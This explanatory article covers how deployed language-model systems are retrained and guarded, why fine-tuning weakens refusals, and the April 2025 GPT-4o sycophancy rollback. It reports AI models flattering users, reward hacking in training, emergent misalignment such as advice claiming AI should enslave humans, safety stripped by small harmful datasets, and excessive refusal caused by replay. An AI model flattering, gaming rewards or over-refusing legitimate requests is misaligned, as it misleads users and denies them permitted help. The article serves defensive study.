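# Guardrails for continuous training and safe inference in production language-model systems

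## What changes in a deployed language-model system, and where can it be checked?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from a very large collection of writing. Companies run these models as services that answer questions, write code or deal with customers, and they keep changing them after release. They train the model on new examples, rewrite its instructions and connect it to new documents. Any of these changes can improve the service, but it can also break something that used to work.

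Operators of these services use two kinds of safeguards. When they retrain a model, they check the new data, test the resulting model and release it gradually. While the model serves users, they rely on guardrails, which are controls outside the model's training that check, change or stop its inputs, outputs or actions. Much of the difficulty comes from how the two interact. Staff adjust a guardrail to suit a particular model, so it may work poorly with the retrained one, and the conversations that guardrails stop or let through can later become training data.

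### The parts of the system

The core of a deployed system is its model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which text the model produces for a given input. Training adjusts these weights. A developer first trains the model on a mass of text, then shapes its behaviour through post-training, using either worked examples or a reward signal. A reward signal scores each response, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to Google Cloud's *Deploy and operate generative AI applications*, a guide last reviewed in November 2024, most businesses prefer to start from an existing model because building one takes so much data, hardware and expertise. They can adapt it by fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning can change all of the weights, or leave them as they are and train an adapter, a small set of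 extra weights that the system combines with the original ones.

The operator adds text to the model's input. The software places a system prompt before the user's message, giving standing instructions such as the assistant's role and the subjects it must avoid. In many systems, a search program also finds relevant pages or records and adds them to the input before the model answers, so a shop's assistant can quote this morning's delivery times even if its weights date from last month. Small edits to this text can matter a lot, and Google Cloud warns that a prompt that works well with one version of a model often works less well with another.

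Filters check the text going into the model and the text coming out. Many are classifiers, models that assign text to a category, here usually allowed or forbidden. A classifier typically produces a score, and the operator sets a threshold that turns the score into a decision. A stricter threshold raises recall, the share of harmful cases the filter catches, but it also tends to raise the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags.

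The model's weights do not change during a conversation. The system adds each new message to the text the model reads before its next reply, and a product with a "memory" usually stores a user's preferences as text and inserts them later. What a user types can change the weights only if the operator later trains on it.

Consider a customer-service assistant that an online retailer runs on a supplier's base model. The figures are illustrative. The assistant receives one million requests a day, and one in a thousand seeks something that the retailer forbids, such as another customer's address or help with a false refund claim. That makes 1,000 forbidden requests a day among 999,000 legitimate ones. An employee who read a thousand logged requests at random would expect to find one. The retailer retrains the adapter every week, and the other parts follow timetables of their own:

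| Part | When it changes in the example |
|---|---|
| Base weights | Once or twice a year, when the retailer moves to a new base model |
| Adapter | Every week |
| System prompt | Whenever staff edit it |
| Retrieved documents | Several times a day, as prices, stock and policies change |
| Filter weights | When the retailer or a supplier retrains the filter |
| Filter thresholds | Within minutes, through a change of settings |
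| Conversation text | With every message |

Four of these seven parts (the prompt, the documents, the thresholds and the conversation) can change without training, so a release process that tests only new weights will miss changes to them. Google Cloud advises operators to keep a version history of every component they can modify, and lists prompt templates, the code that links components, external datasets and adapters. The list omits filter thresholds but should include them, because changing one affects what users can obtain from the system.

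### Continuous training, as Google developed it

Continuous training means automatically retraining a deployed model on new data and putting the result into service. The practice is older than today's assistants. Google had run a machine-learning platform named Sibyl since 2007, and in 2017 it launched an internal successor, TensorFlow Extended (TFX), built around its TensorFlow software library. *Towards ML Engineering* (Katsiapis, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2020) recounts this history and dates TFX's public release to 2019. It also argues that when data arrive regularly and frequently, it is unrealistic to expect a person to start each retraining by hand.

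*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes a platform with continuous training as one of its design principles. A model could train on a moving window of data, such as the last few days of a log, and start from its predecessor's weights. The case study was the Google Play app store, where models were refreshed continuously as new data arrived. Google reported a 2% rise in app installs there and attributed it to better analysis of data and models.

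In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) examined 3,000 TFX pipelines, which are chains of automated steps that turn data into a working model. Over four months, these pipelines trained more than 450,000 models. They averaged seven updates a day each, although most produced about one. Only one retraining in four led to a deployment. The others might have failed a check, performed no better than the model in service, or come too soon after the last release for the deployment software to accept them.

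About half of the pipelines included the standard checks that block a release when the data contain errors or the model performs poorly. Some of the rest may have had custom checks, but the proportion is low for pipelines that all fed live products. The computing load may be part of the reason, since analysing and validating data and models took roughly 35% of all computation, more than training did.

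Google Cloud's *MLOps* guidance, last reviewed in August 2024, divides the process into eight steps. The operator extracts data from its sources, analyses its structure, and prepares it by cleaning it and splitting it into training, validation and test sets. The operator then trains a model and evaluates it on the test set, which was not used in training. Next comes model validation, which checks whether the model is good enough to deploy, normally by comparing it with a baseline. The operator then deploys the model and monitors its performance, and this monitoring may trigger the process again.

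Google Cloud lists five triggers for a new run:

- a person starts it by hand;
- a schedule starts it, daily, weekly or monthly;
- new training data become available at irregular times;
- the model's performance falls noticeably;
- the incoming data change significantly in their statistical distribution.

The last of these is a case of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behavior. The retailer's assistant uses the schedule, with a weekly run that applies the same training code to new conversations. If the retailer rewrites that code or changes the model's design, Google Cloud's architecture guide for TFX treats the result as a new pipeline, which has to go through its own software tests before it trains anything for production.

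Data validation takes place before training and is used to decide whether training should proceed. When expected fields are missing or contain unexpected values, Google Cloud advises stopping the run so that people can investigate. When the data's structure is sound but its statistical patterns have changed, it advises retraining to capture the change. Retraining needs care in the retailer's case, because a surge of unusual messages may reflect a faulty product or a group of users trying to influence the model.

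Model validation takes place after training, before the retrained model, called the candidate, replaces the version serving users. The operator compares the two models on a test dataset, checks whether performance holds up across segments such as regions, and confirms that the candidate works with the serving software.

Neither check can replace the other. Baylor and colleagues give the example of training data that accidentally include the answer the model is supposed to predict. The resulting model easily passes validation but does badly in production, where the answer is not available. Something similar could happen to the retailer if a human agent's closing note, "refund approved", were mistakenly logged on the customer's side of the conversations. The test data would contain the same notes, so the candidate would look excellent in testing.

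Salama, Kazmierczak and Schut (2021), in *Practitioners guide to MLOps*, describe both validations as gatekeepers, because no one watches automated runs. Here, too, a "gate" is a check that a dataset or candidate must pass before the process continues. Salama and colleagues add that training and evaluation data can change until the pipeline's procedures no longer suit them, so the gates also need periodic revision.

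### What is harder when the output is text

Google Cloud states that its scheme applies primarily to predictive AI systems, whose output is typically a number or a category. A retailer might use one to estimate which customers will leave, then count the errors some months later, when it knows who left. It can't count errors this way in replies to a customer who writes "my parcel hasn't arrived", because many replies would be acceptable and reasonable people will disagree about which is best. In its guide for generative AI, Google Cloud acknowledges that established metrics for translations and summaries are not always sufficient. It suggests custom tests, or a second language model as judge, provided the automated scores agree with human judgement.

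The inputs are open-ended as well. A model that predicts departures receives the same columns of data every time, whereas the assistant receives whatever people type, including attempts to trick it. A test set can only sample that range. Testing is harder still because the same prompt may produce different replies. If a candidate has a 1% chance of giving a forbidden reply to a certain prompt, it has a 99% chance of passing a single trial and a 37% chance of passing a hundred in a row.

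An accuracy score does not capture some behaviour. For example, the assistant may state the refund policy correctly but disclose another customer's address in the same reply. If the retailer instead measures the share of conversations that end without a human agent, a candidate model that promised everyone a refund would score very well. Google's scheme is still useful for deciding where to place checks, but much less useful for deciding what they should measure.

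### How often the weights change

The usual practice for language models appears to be occasional post-training updates. A team gathers data, trains a new version, tests it and releases it, as OpenAI did with successive updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Google Cloud considers repeatedly tuning an existing model more practical than fully retraining it, because of the cost, and expects a chatbot to need tuning more often than a system that summarises text.

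Some operators retrain faster, in a loop measured in hours. Google was routinely doing this with predictive models by 2021. The practice is newer for language models, though Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has run a loop of about five hours. The version in service stays fixed until the next one replaces it, so operators can still test each new version and block its release if it fails. But requiring every version to pass a day-long test would slow a five-hour loop.

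Continual learning would go further and let the weights change during use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant practice as deploying a static model and discarding the experience it accumulates. The paper's method, developed at Microsoft Research, collects transcripts from the deployed model and has the model write notes on the lessons in them. It then trains the model to respond without the notes as a frozen copy of itself responds with them. The updated model is deployed and the process repeats. Success rates rose over successive rounds, but the tests consisted of two text-based games, and the largest model had eight billion weights, which is small by current standards. The weights changed on a server between rounds, never during a conversation, so a gate could check each update before deployment.

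There is little evidence about whether commercial products update a model's weights during use. A partner at the law firm Trilegal, writing in Mint in 2026, stated that weights remain static after release and described models that learn in use as something AI laboratories had not yet released, probably because of safety concerns. That article is an opinion column, and Dong and colleagues did not survey products either. Weights that change during use therefore seem to have been mainly a research subject in 2026 rather than a normal feature of widely used assistants, though a specialised product may have adopted them with little publicity. If the practice spreads, testing before release will lose much of its value because, as the Mint columnist points out, a test describes the model only as it was on the day of testing.

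### One week of the customer-service assistant

Suppose a customer tells a retailer's assistant that a parcel has not arrived. An input filter scores the message before the model reads it, which is the retailer's first chance to stop a forbidden request. The software then retrieves the order record, and a permission check can ensure that it fetches only this customer's. The model drafts a reply, and an output filter scores the draft before the customer sees it. If either filter flags something, the system may refuse or send the request to a fallback, another model that is usually less capable. If the assistant can also issue refunds through the payment software, it is an agent, a language model that acts through tools. Another control can then cap the refund or hold it until a person approves it.

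The system logs each exchange. Google Cloud recommends recording the inputs, the outputs, the intermediate steps and the configuration in use. Without this record, staff may be unable to tell whether a bad answer came from the weights, the prompt or a retrieved page. Monitoring uses the same log and can alert staff if complaints or filter scores start to change.

By Sunday night the log holds seven million requests, about 7,000 of them for something forbidden. The retailer selects a small part of the log for training. Staff have to remove personal details from it and decide whether to include blocked requests and, if so, what reply to pair with each. The retailer then validates the dataset and, if it passes, trains a candidate adapter on it.

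The retailer tests the candidate inside the complete system, with the live prompt, documents and filters. It compares the results with those of the current version and those of a reference version, which is a fixed, approved earlier model. If it compared each candidate only with the previous week's model and tolerated a loss of half a percentage point each time, it could lose 26 points in a year without one failed comparison. Some of the tests are blocking evaluations, which stop the release if the candidate fails them. The retailer only records the results of the others.

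A candidate that passes enters a registry, together with a record of its data, settings and test results. It then goes to a small share of users before the rest, which engineers call a canary release. For a live comparison of old and new versions, Google Cloud suggests giving the new model 10% to 20% of traffic. For the retailer, that would be 100,000 to 200,000 requests a day, of which only 100 to 200 would be forbidden. If the results are poor, a rollback returns that traffic to the earlier version. Otherwise the new version replaces the old one for all users. The filters still have the thresholds that staff chose while observing the old model's replies, so the retailer has to test the filters again.

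## Why does training on ordinary new data weaken safety behaviour, and what limits the loss?

The retailer's weekly run trains its adapter on conversations about parcels, refunds and stock. The resulting candidate may refuse requests for malware or a stranger's address less reliably than the current version does, even though none of the conversations shows the assistant complying with such a request.

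### How a network forgets

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps. At each step, the software measures the model's error on a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly. It then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Everything the model could already do depends on the same weights, so a step that improves replies about parcels can worsen replies about something else.

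For a small step, the effect on earlier behaviour depends on two gradients:

change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g_new and g_old are the gradients of the error on the new examples and on examples of the earlier behaviour. The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is positive, the step reduces both errors, but if it is negative, the old error rises while the new one falls. Ordinary fine-tuning cannot detect this conflict because the batch contains no old examples from which to compute g_old. Researchers call the resulting rise in the old error catastrophic forgetting.

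Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, apply this account to safety by treating safety training as the first task and the operator's data as the second, which lets them use existing remedies for forgetting. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why refusals should weaken more than, say, grammar.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. A reply that starts "I can't help with" will therefore probably continue as a refusal, and one that starts "Sure, first you" will probably continue as instructions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a model chooses the first few tokens of its reply. Even models without safety training tended to refuse harmful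 requests when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal.

Fine-tuning can therefore undo a refusal just by shifting the probabilities of a reply's first few words, without erasing anything the model has learned about harm. Training on the retailer's conversations could plausibly cause this shift, since nearly every reply in them begins by helping.

Safety behaviour may also weaken because developers use vastly more text in the initial training than in the safety training that follows. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes models as elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their behaviour before safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that fits this description. The training examples that damaged safety most also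 left the models closest to their pretrained versions. This link is a correlation, and the supporting analysis of gradient directions gave modest results that varied between models.

The loss may also be abrupt. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, altered the weights of safety-trained models by random amounts. Small changes left refusals intact, but refusals collapsed once the changes passed a certain size, whereas general ability declined gradually. If retraining follows the same pattern, the retailer could see steady refusal scores for several weeks and then a sharp drop. Training does not move weights at random, though, so it may not follow this pattern.

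### From the 2023 result to recent measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They showed that training on as few as ten harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that ordinary, harmless instruction-following datasets could also weaken it. Later experimenters have mostly used open-weight models (those anyone can download) with eight billion weights or fewer. They usually report attack success, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful reply, as judged by another model.

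In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three such models on seven harmless tasks, including school mathematics, medical questions and translation. Afterwards, the attack success rate averaged 20.2% for Llama 3 8B, 19.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 78.8% for Mistral 7B, which was already weak before fine-tuning. The rate also varied by task. For Llama, it was 14.0% after translation and 31.0% after the mathematics dataset, GSM8K.

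Zhang and colleagues dispute earlier work on specialised tasks, which had concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. They suggest that the earlier tests used well-protected models and cautious learning rates. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, safety fell further in most cases, but accuracy on the new task generally improved. An operator who tunes the learning rate for accuracy alone may therefore choose a setting that weakens safety more.

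Other experiments with GSM8K produced quite different figures. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained five models on it and measured attack success between 10.7% and 29.0%, up from between 0.3% and 8.7% before training. Alssum and colleagues measured 66.0% for Llama 2 7B after training on GSM8K, 46.4% after training on code and 6.2% after training on film-review sentiment. They had started from the base model and given it their own safety training with 10,000 examples, while the other two teams started from versions that the developers had already safety-trained. Such limited safety training may be easier to lose. The test prompts, judges and training settings also differed, so no single percentage describes how much fine-tuning weakens safety.

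These benchmarks test whether a model refuses requests for content such as malware or hate speech. The retailer's assistant mostly has to refuse requests for customer data and false refund claims, which look much more like its ordinary work. Training on refund conversations might weaken those refusals more than the benchmarks suggest, or it might strengthen them if the conversations include good examples of saying no. None of these experiments tested rules set by an operator.

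### When narrow data changes behaviour broadly

A model can also learn a tendency from its training data and apply it to unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were what the team called misaligned, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

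In the control runs, the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on the conduct that the examples imply, in this case harming a user who has not agreed to it. Unlike a model trained to comply with harmful requests, the misaligned model still refused many of them, so a test that only counts refusals could miss the problem.

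Later researchers found that the effect did not depend on training with code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. It appeared in models as small as half a billion weights, and training a very small adapter was enough to cause it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a similar effect when a model learned to cheat on programming tests. The misalignment spread much less when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in that exercise, which agrees with the security-class control.

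The effect may be easier to reverse than to predict. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). All these training sets were far more uniform than a log of customer conversations. A retailer whose staff regularly talked customers out of valid refunds would have some data of this kind in its log, but it is unknown how much would be needed to change the assistant's general behaviour.

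### Replaying earlier safety examples

The most direct remedy, called replay, is to keep a set of harmful requests paired with safe replies and mix some into the new training data. Training then reduces the error on these examples as well as on the new data, which makes updates that would weaken refusals less likely.

Alssum and colleagues had the most success with a version called Dark Experience Replay. Before fine-tuning, they stored each safety prompt with the scores that the safe model had given to every next token. During fine-tuning, they penalised the squared difference between those scores and the new model's. The scores carry more information than the text of a refusal because they also show how likely the safe model was to open its response in other ways.

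With a stock equal to 5% of the task data (250 examples for GSM8K), attack success fell from 66.0% to 0.5% after training on GSM8K and from 46.4% to 0.5% after training on code. The paper reports a loss of under two percentage points on the new task, but its GSM8K results show a loss of 2.8 points, from 24.8% of problems solved to 22.0%.

They also tested a method that uses the stored safety examples only as a check. It computes the gradient on these examples and, when this conflicts with the gradient on the new data, removes the conflicting part of the update. In the formula above, this prevents g_old · g_new from being negative. On harmless data, the method worked nearly as well as Dark Experience Replay, with 0.9% attack success after training on GSM8K. It did much worse when a tenth of the training data was harmful.

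The effect of replay depends heavily on which safety examples are used. Zhang and colleagues mixed one safety example with every hundred task examples, drawing at random from one of two public collections, Aegis or BeaverTails. Average attack success for Llama was 20.2% without safety data, 7.5% with Aegis examples and 59.2% with BeaverTails examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. This explanation is credible because BeaverTails contains unsafe replies as well as safe ones, and Alssum and colleagues took their deliberately harmful training data from it.

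DataRx, Zhang and colleagues' method, chooses the examples by comparing two replies to each harmful request: the safe reply in the collection and the model's current reply. It uses the model's internal activations to estimate how strongly each reply resembles a refusal, then selects the requests with the largest gap between the two estimates, so examples the model already handles well get low priority. BeaverTails examples selected this way reduced Llama's attack success to 13.7%. The fairer comparison is with the 20.2% from no safety data, though the paper's abstract uses the 59.2% from random mixing. Aegis examples reduced attack success to 4.3%. Accuracy on the new tasks generally stayed within about two percentage points.

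The other drawback of replay is excessive refusal. In tests where a tenth of the GSM8K training data was harmful, Alssum and colleagues found that a model trained with Dark Experience Replay refused 14.4% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. They did not report the figure for harmless training data. Few customers write prompts like these, but if replay made the assistant refuse even one in 200 of the retailer's 999,000 legitimate daily requests, that would be about 5,000 refusals a day, five times the number of forbidden requests.

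### Penalising distance from the old model

An operator can instead train on the new data alone and penalise the model for departing from an approved earlier version. The usual way is to add a second term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L = α · L_task + β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

L_task is the ordinary error on the new examples, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the replies in the data. θ is the set of weights being trained, and π_θ is the set of probabilities that the model with those weights gives to possible replies. π_ref is the corresponding set from the reference model, whose weights stay frozen. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. α and β set how much each term counts.

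The penalty depends on the order of the two models. Goel and colleagues put the new model first in their general formula, as here, but put the reference first when they explain the calculation. With the reference first, the penalty is especially heavy when the new model stops giving replies that were likely under the reference.

A fixed β is hard to choose. Goel and colleagues tried several settings while training two 3-billion-parameter models on purely harmful examples. Attack success exceeded 89% with β at 0.1, but was only 9.3% for one model and 6.7% for the other with β at 0.9. However, a penalty this strong also limits how much the model can learn from useful data.

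The penalty has a further weakness when the new data are harmless, because it normally compares the two models only on inputs from the training set. It can keep the assistant's replies about parcels close to the old ones without comparing how the two models answer a request for malware. This may explain why a KL penalty made little difference in Bach and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5, where average attack success was 33.5% with it and 36.7% without it.

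It can't be the whole explanation, because one method that compares models only on the new data worked. Alssum and colleagues penalised differences in the models' final internal activations, whereas the KL term compares output probabilities. Attack success after training on GSM8K fell from 66.0% to 2.7%, but the share of problems solved also fell, from 24.8% to 20.4%, the largest loss on that task among the methods they tried. Matching internal activations may preserve more of the safe behaviour, or the penalty may have been stronger. A direct comparison in the same set-up would be needed to tell which.

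Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed another version, constrained fine-tuning, which uses the finding about opening words. It holds the first few tokens of each reply close to the old model and leaves later ones freer to change. When Goel and colleagues tried it with GSM8K, attack success fell from 12.3% to 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.0% to 20.0% for the smallest Qwen model.

Adaptive regularisation varies the strength of the penalty during training. In the method of Goel and colleagues, a safety score s between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

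β = 0.1 + 0.8s, and α = 1 − β

Training therefore holds the model close to the reference on risky batches and lets it learn freely on safe ones. The risk score can come from a second language model that judges replies, or from a probe, a small classifier that reads the reference model's internal activations before that model generates any text. The judge added 17.5% to training time and the probe almost nothing. Memory use roughly doubled unless the team stored the reference model's outputs in advance, which took about 74 gigabytes for 300 long examples. At that rate, 10,000 examples would need about 2.5 terabytes.

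The method did best when the training data were harmful, the case it was designed for. After training on 300 harmful examples, attack success stayed below 10% in all five models, compared with about 97% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gains were uneven on the harmless GSM8K data. Attack success fell from 12.3% to 2.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 29.0% to 19.0% in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. A score designed to detect harmful requests will presumably stay low on arithmetic problems, which keeps the penalty close to its minimum.

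The same experiment is weak evidence of how much adaptive regularisation hinders learning a new task. Accuracy on GSM8K was higher with adaptive regularisation than with ordinary fine-tuning, but four of the five models had been even more accurate before fine-tuning. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, fell from 86.7% to 65.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 69.6% with the adaptive method. Staying close to the old model appears to do little harm when the old model was better at the task. The retailer retrains because the current version lacks something, so the same restraint could hinder its training more.

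### Restricting which weights change

The retailer's adapter already restricts which weights change, but this alone offers little protection. All four teams whose measurements are given above used adapters in their main experiments, and their models still became less safe. A small set of added weights can still change the opening words of a reply.

Elastic weight consolidation tries to protect the weights that matter most to the earlier behaviour. It estimates the importance of each weight from how strongly the error on the old task responds to it, then adds a penalty for moving that weight:

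(λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i,safe)²

F_i is the estimated importance of weight i, θ_i its present value, θ_i,safe its value in the safe model, and λ the strength of the penalty. Training sums this term over all the weights. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time after training on GSM8K. After training on code, attack success fell to 8.7%, but the model's score on the coding test also fell, from 20.7% to 8.5%. The method froze weights needed for the new skill and, on GSM8K, failed to preserve those needed for refusals.

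O-LoRA restricts directions of change instead of individual weights. It trains a new adapter for each task and keeps its changes at right angles to those of earlier adapters, so that one task interferes less with another. Bach and colleagues found that it added only 3% to training time and protected safety fairly well. However, Qwen2.5 scored 56.6% on GSM8K straight after training on it with O-LoRA, compared with 67.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The retailer's weekly rounds teach much the same thing, so keeping each week's changes at right angles to earlier ones could hinder learning. The experiments used a different task in every round, so they didn't test this.

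### Choosing examples by their gradients

Bach and colleagues remove the most damaging training examples instead of modifying the loss or the weights directly. An example produces a large gradient when its reply is very different from what the model would have written. Their method drops examples with extreme errors, measures the gradient of each remaining one, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. It doesn't require a set of safety examples.

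Before a single round of training on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded 2.1% of the time. Training on the fifth of the examples with the largest gradients raised this rate to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random fifth and 5.8% for the middle fifth by gradient size. In a longer test, training on the examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety even better, but performance on the new tasks was about one to two points lower. Capping the size of every gradient, which is more common and takes less computation, helped very little, so the content of the examples seems to matter as well as the size of the step.

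The method takes about 50% more training time. It may also discard the examples the operator most wants the model to learn from. The examples with the largest gradients in Dolly were mostly short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, while the aligned model tended to write at length. If a retailer wanted brisk replies such as "Yes, until Friday", the filter could remove the examples that teach them. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, scored 69.9% on GSM8K immediately after training on selected examples, compared with 76.6% after training on all of them.

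### Does the protection last over many rounds?

Most of these results come from one round of fine-tuning, but Bach and colleagues trained each model on four datasets in succession: Dolly, GSM8K, medical questions and reading comprehension. The figures below are averages over the versions these rounds produced.

| Method | Attack success, Qwen2.5 7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, Qwen3 4B |
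|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradient-based selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Gradient-based selection worked best on all three models, but random selection also helped, so part of the benefit, nearly half on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, probably comes from training on less data. Selection also preserved earlier skills. After the last round, Qwen3's accuracy on GSM8K was 61.8% with selection and 40.4% without it, which more than made up for the weaker start. The comparison did not include replay, the strongest method in the single-round tests on harmless data.

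The averages cover large differences between rounds. For Llama 3.1 under ordinary fine-tuning, the 44.2% average has a standard deviation of 22.5 points, which the paper attributes mainly to variation between the training stages. Safety may have worsened steadily, or dropped after one dataset and partly recovered after the next. The order of the datasets also mattered. With two other orders, attack success for Llama under gradient-based selection was about 1% instead of 18.3%. The retailer would complete four rounds in its first month, and its rounds would resemble one another much more than these did.

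The starting point for each training run affects how far the single-round evidence applies. If the retailer trains every candidate from the same approved model on a growing collection of conversations, each candidate goes through only one round, though that round gets longer each time. If it continues from last week's adapter, which takes less compute, damage can build up. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this if π_ref is last week's model. Using the fixed reference version instead limits the total change, but the penalty then also restricts a year's worth of changes that the retailer wanted.

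## What goes wrong when users' reactions become the training signal?

Replay and the other remedies assume that the retailer already has good replies to train on. Its log holds a reply to every request but doesn't mark which replies were right. It does record how customers reacted, such as by clicking a thumbs-up, complaining or leaving. Training on these reactions is much cheaper than paying people to grade conversations, but it can make the model better at getting favorable reactions without making its replies more accurate, because a wrong reply can still please a customer.

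### How reactions become rewards

Ratings are the simplest signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's AI assistant. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. At that rate, the retailer would collect about 1,000 hearts a day. During training the model writes new replies that no user has seen, so the team first trained a second model on a million past examples to predict how likely a reply was to receive a heart, then used that prediction as a reward.

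A follow-up message carries more information than a rating. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, noticed that a model often improves its answer once it has read the user's next message. Their method therefore calculates the probability of each token in the original reply twice, with and without that message, and compares the two:

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

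Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message, y_i is the i-th token of the reply, and y_<i are the tokens before it. Training makes a token more likely when A_i is positive and less likely when A_i is negative. For example, if a user asks for a more direct answer, the filler words in the original reply get negative values of A_i.

Programmers leave a third kind of evidence when they keep, change or delete code that an assistant has suggested. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this evidence to train a code-completion tool at Tencent. Once a developer had moved on, the team extracted the code that remained where the tool had made its suggestion and trained the model to produce that code. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, though the team also improved its data filtering during that time. The team acknowledges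 that the final code may be a quick workaround rather than the best solution.

Developers have reasons besides cost to want this data. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines that may not match what ordinary users care about. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor point out that simulating the computer that runs a program is much easier than simulating the person directing the work. Real users make vague requests and change their minds, which exposes errors that a simulation misses.

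Any reward built from users' reactions is a stand-in for what the operator wants. Reward hacking occurs when training raises that reward through behaviour the operator did not intend.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, all of which OpenAI counted as sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it.

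For major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI usually tested many small changes separately and then combined them into a single model. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

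For example, suppose the reward is a weighted average of two scores, one for quality and one for agreeableness. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for agreeableness, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Now suppose two changes to the reward each add a fifth of the total weight to agreeableness, which starts at zero. With either change alone, the honest reply still wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so testing the changes separately would reveal no problem. With both, agreeableness has two fifths of the weight, and the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

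These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the ratings reward. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

The review before release produced mostly good results. Offline tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly chosen groups, seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so the test was partly measuring the same reactions that training had just rewarded. This made it poorly suited to revealing that the reward was the problem.

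None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the model because users had liked it. It later called that decision wrong.

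| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed account |

The prompt change quickly reduced much of the harm because it didn't change the weights. Restoring the old weights took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. By then the update had been fully released for about three days in a product with 500 million weekly users.

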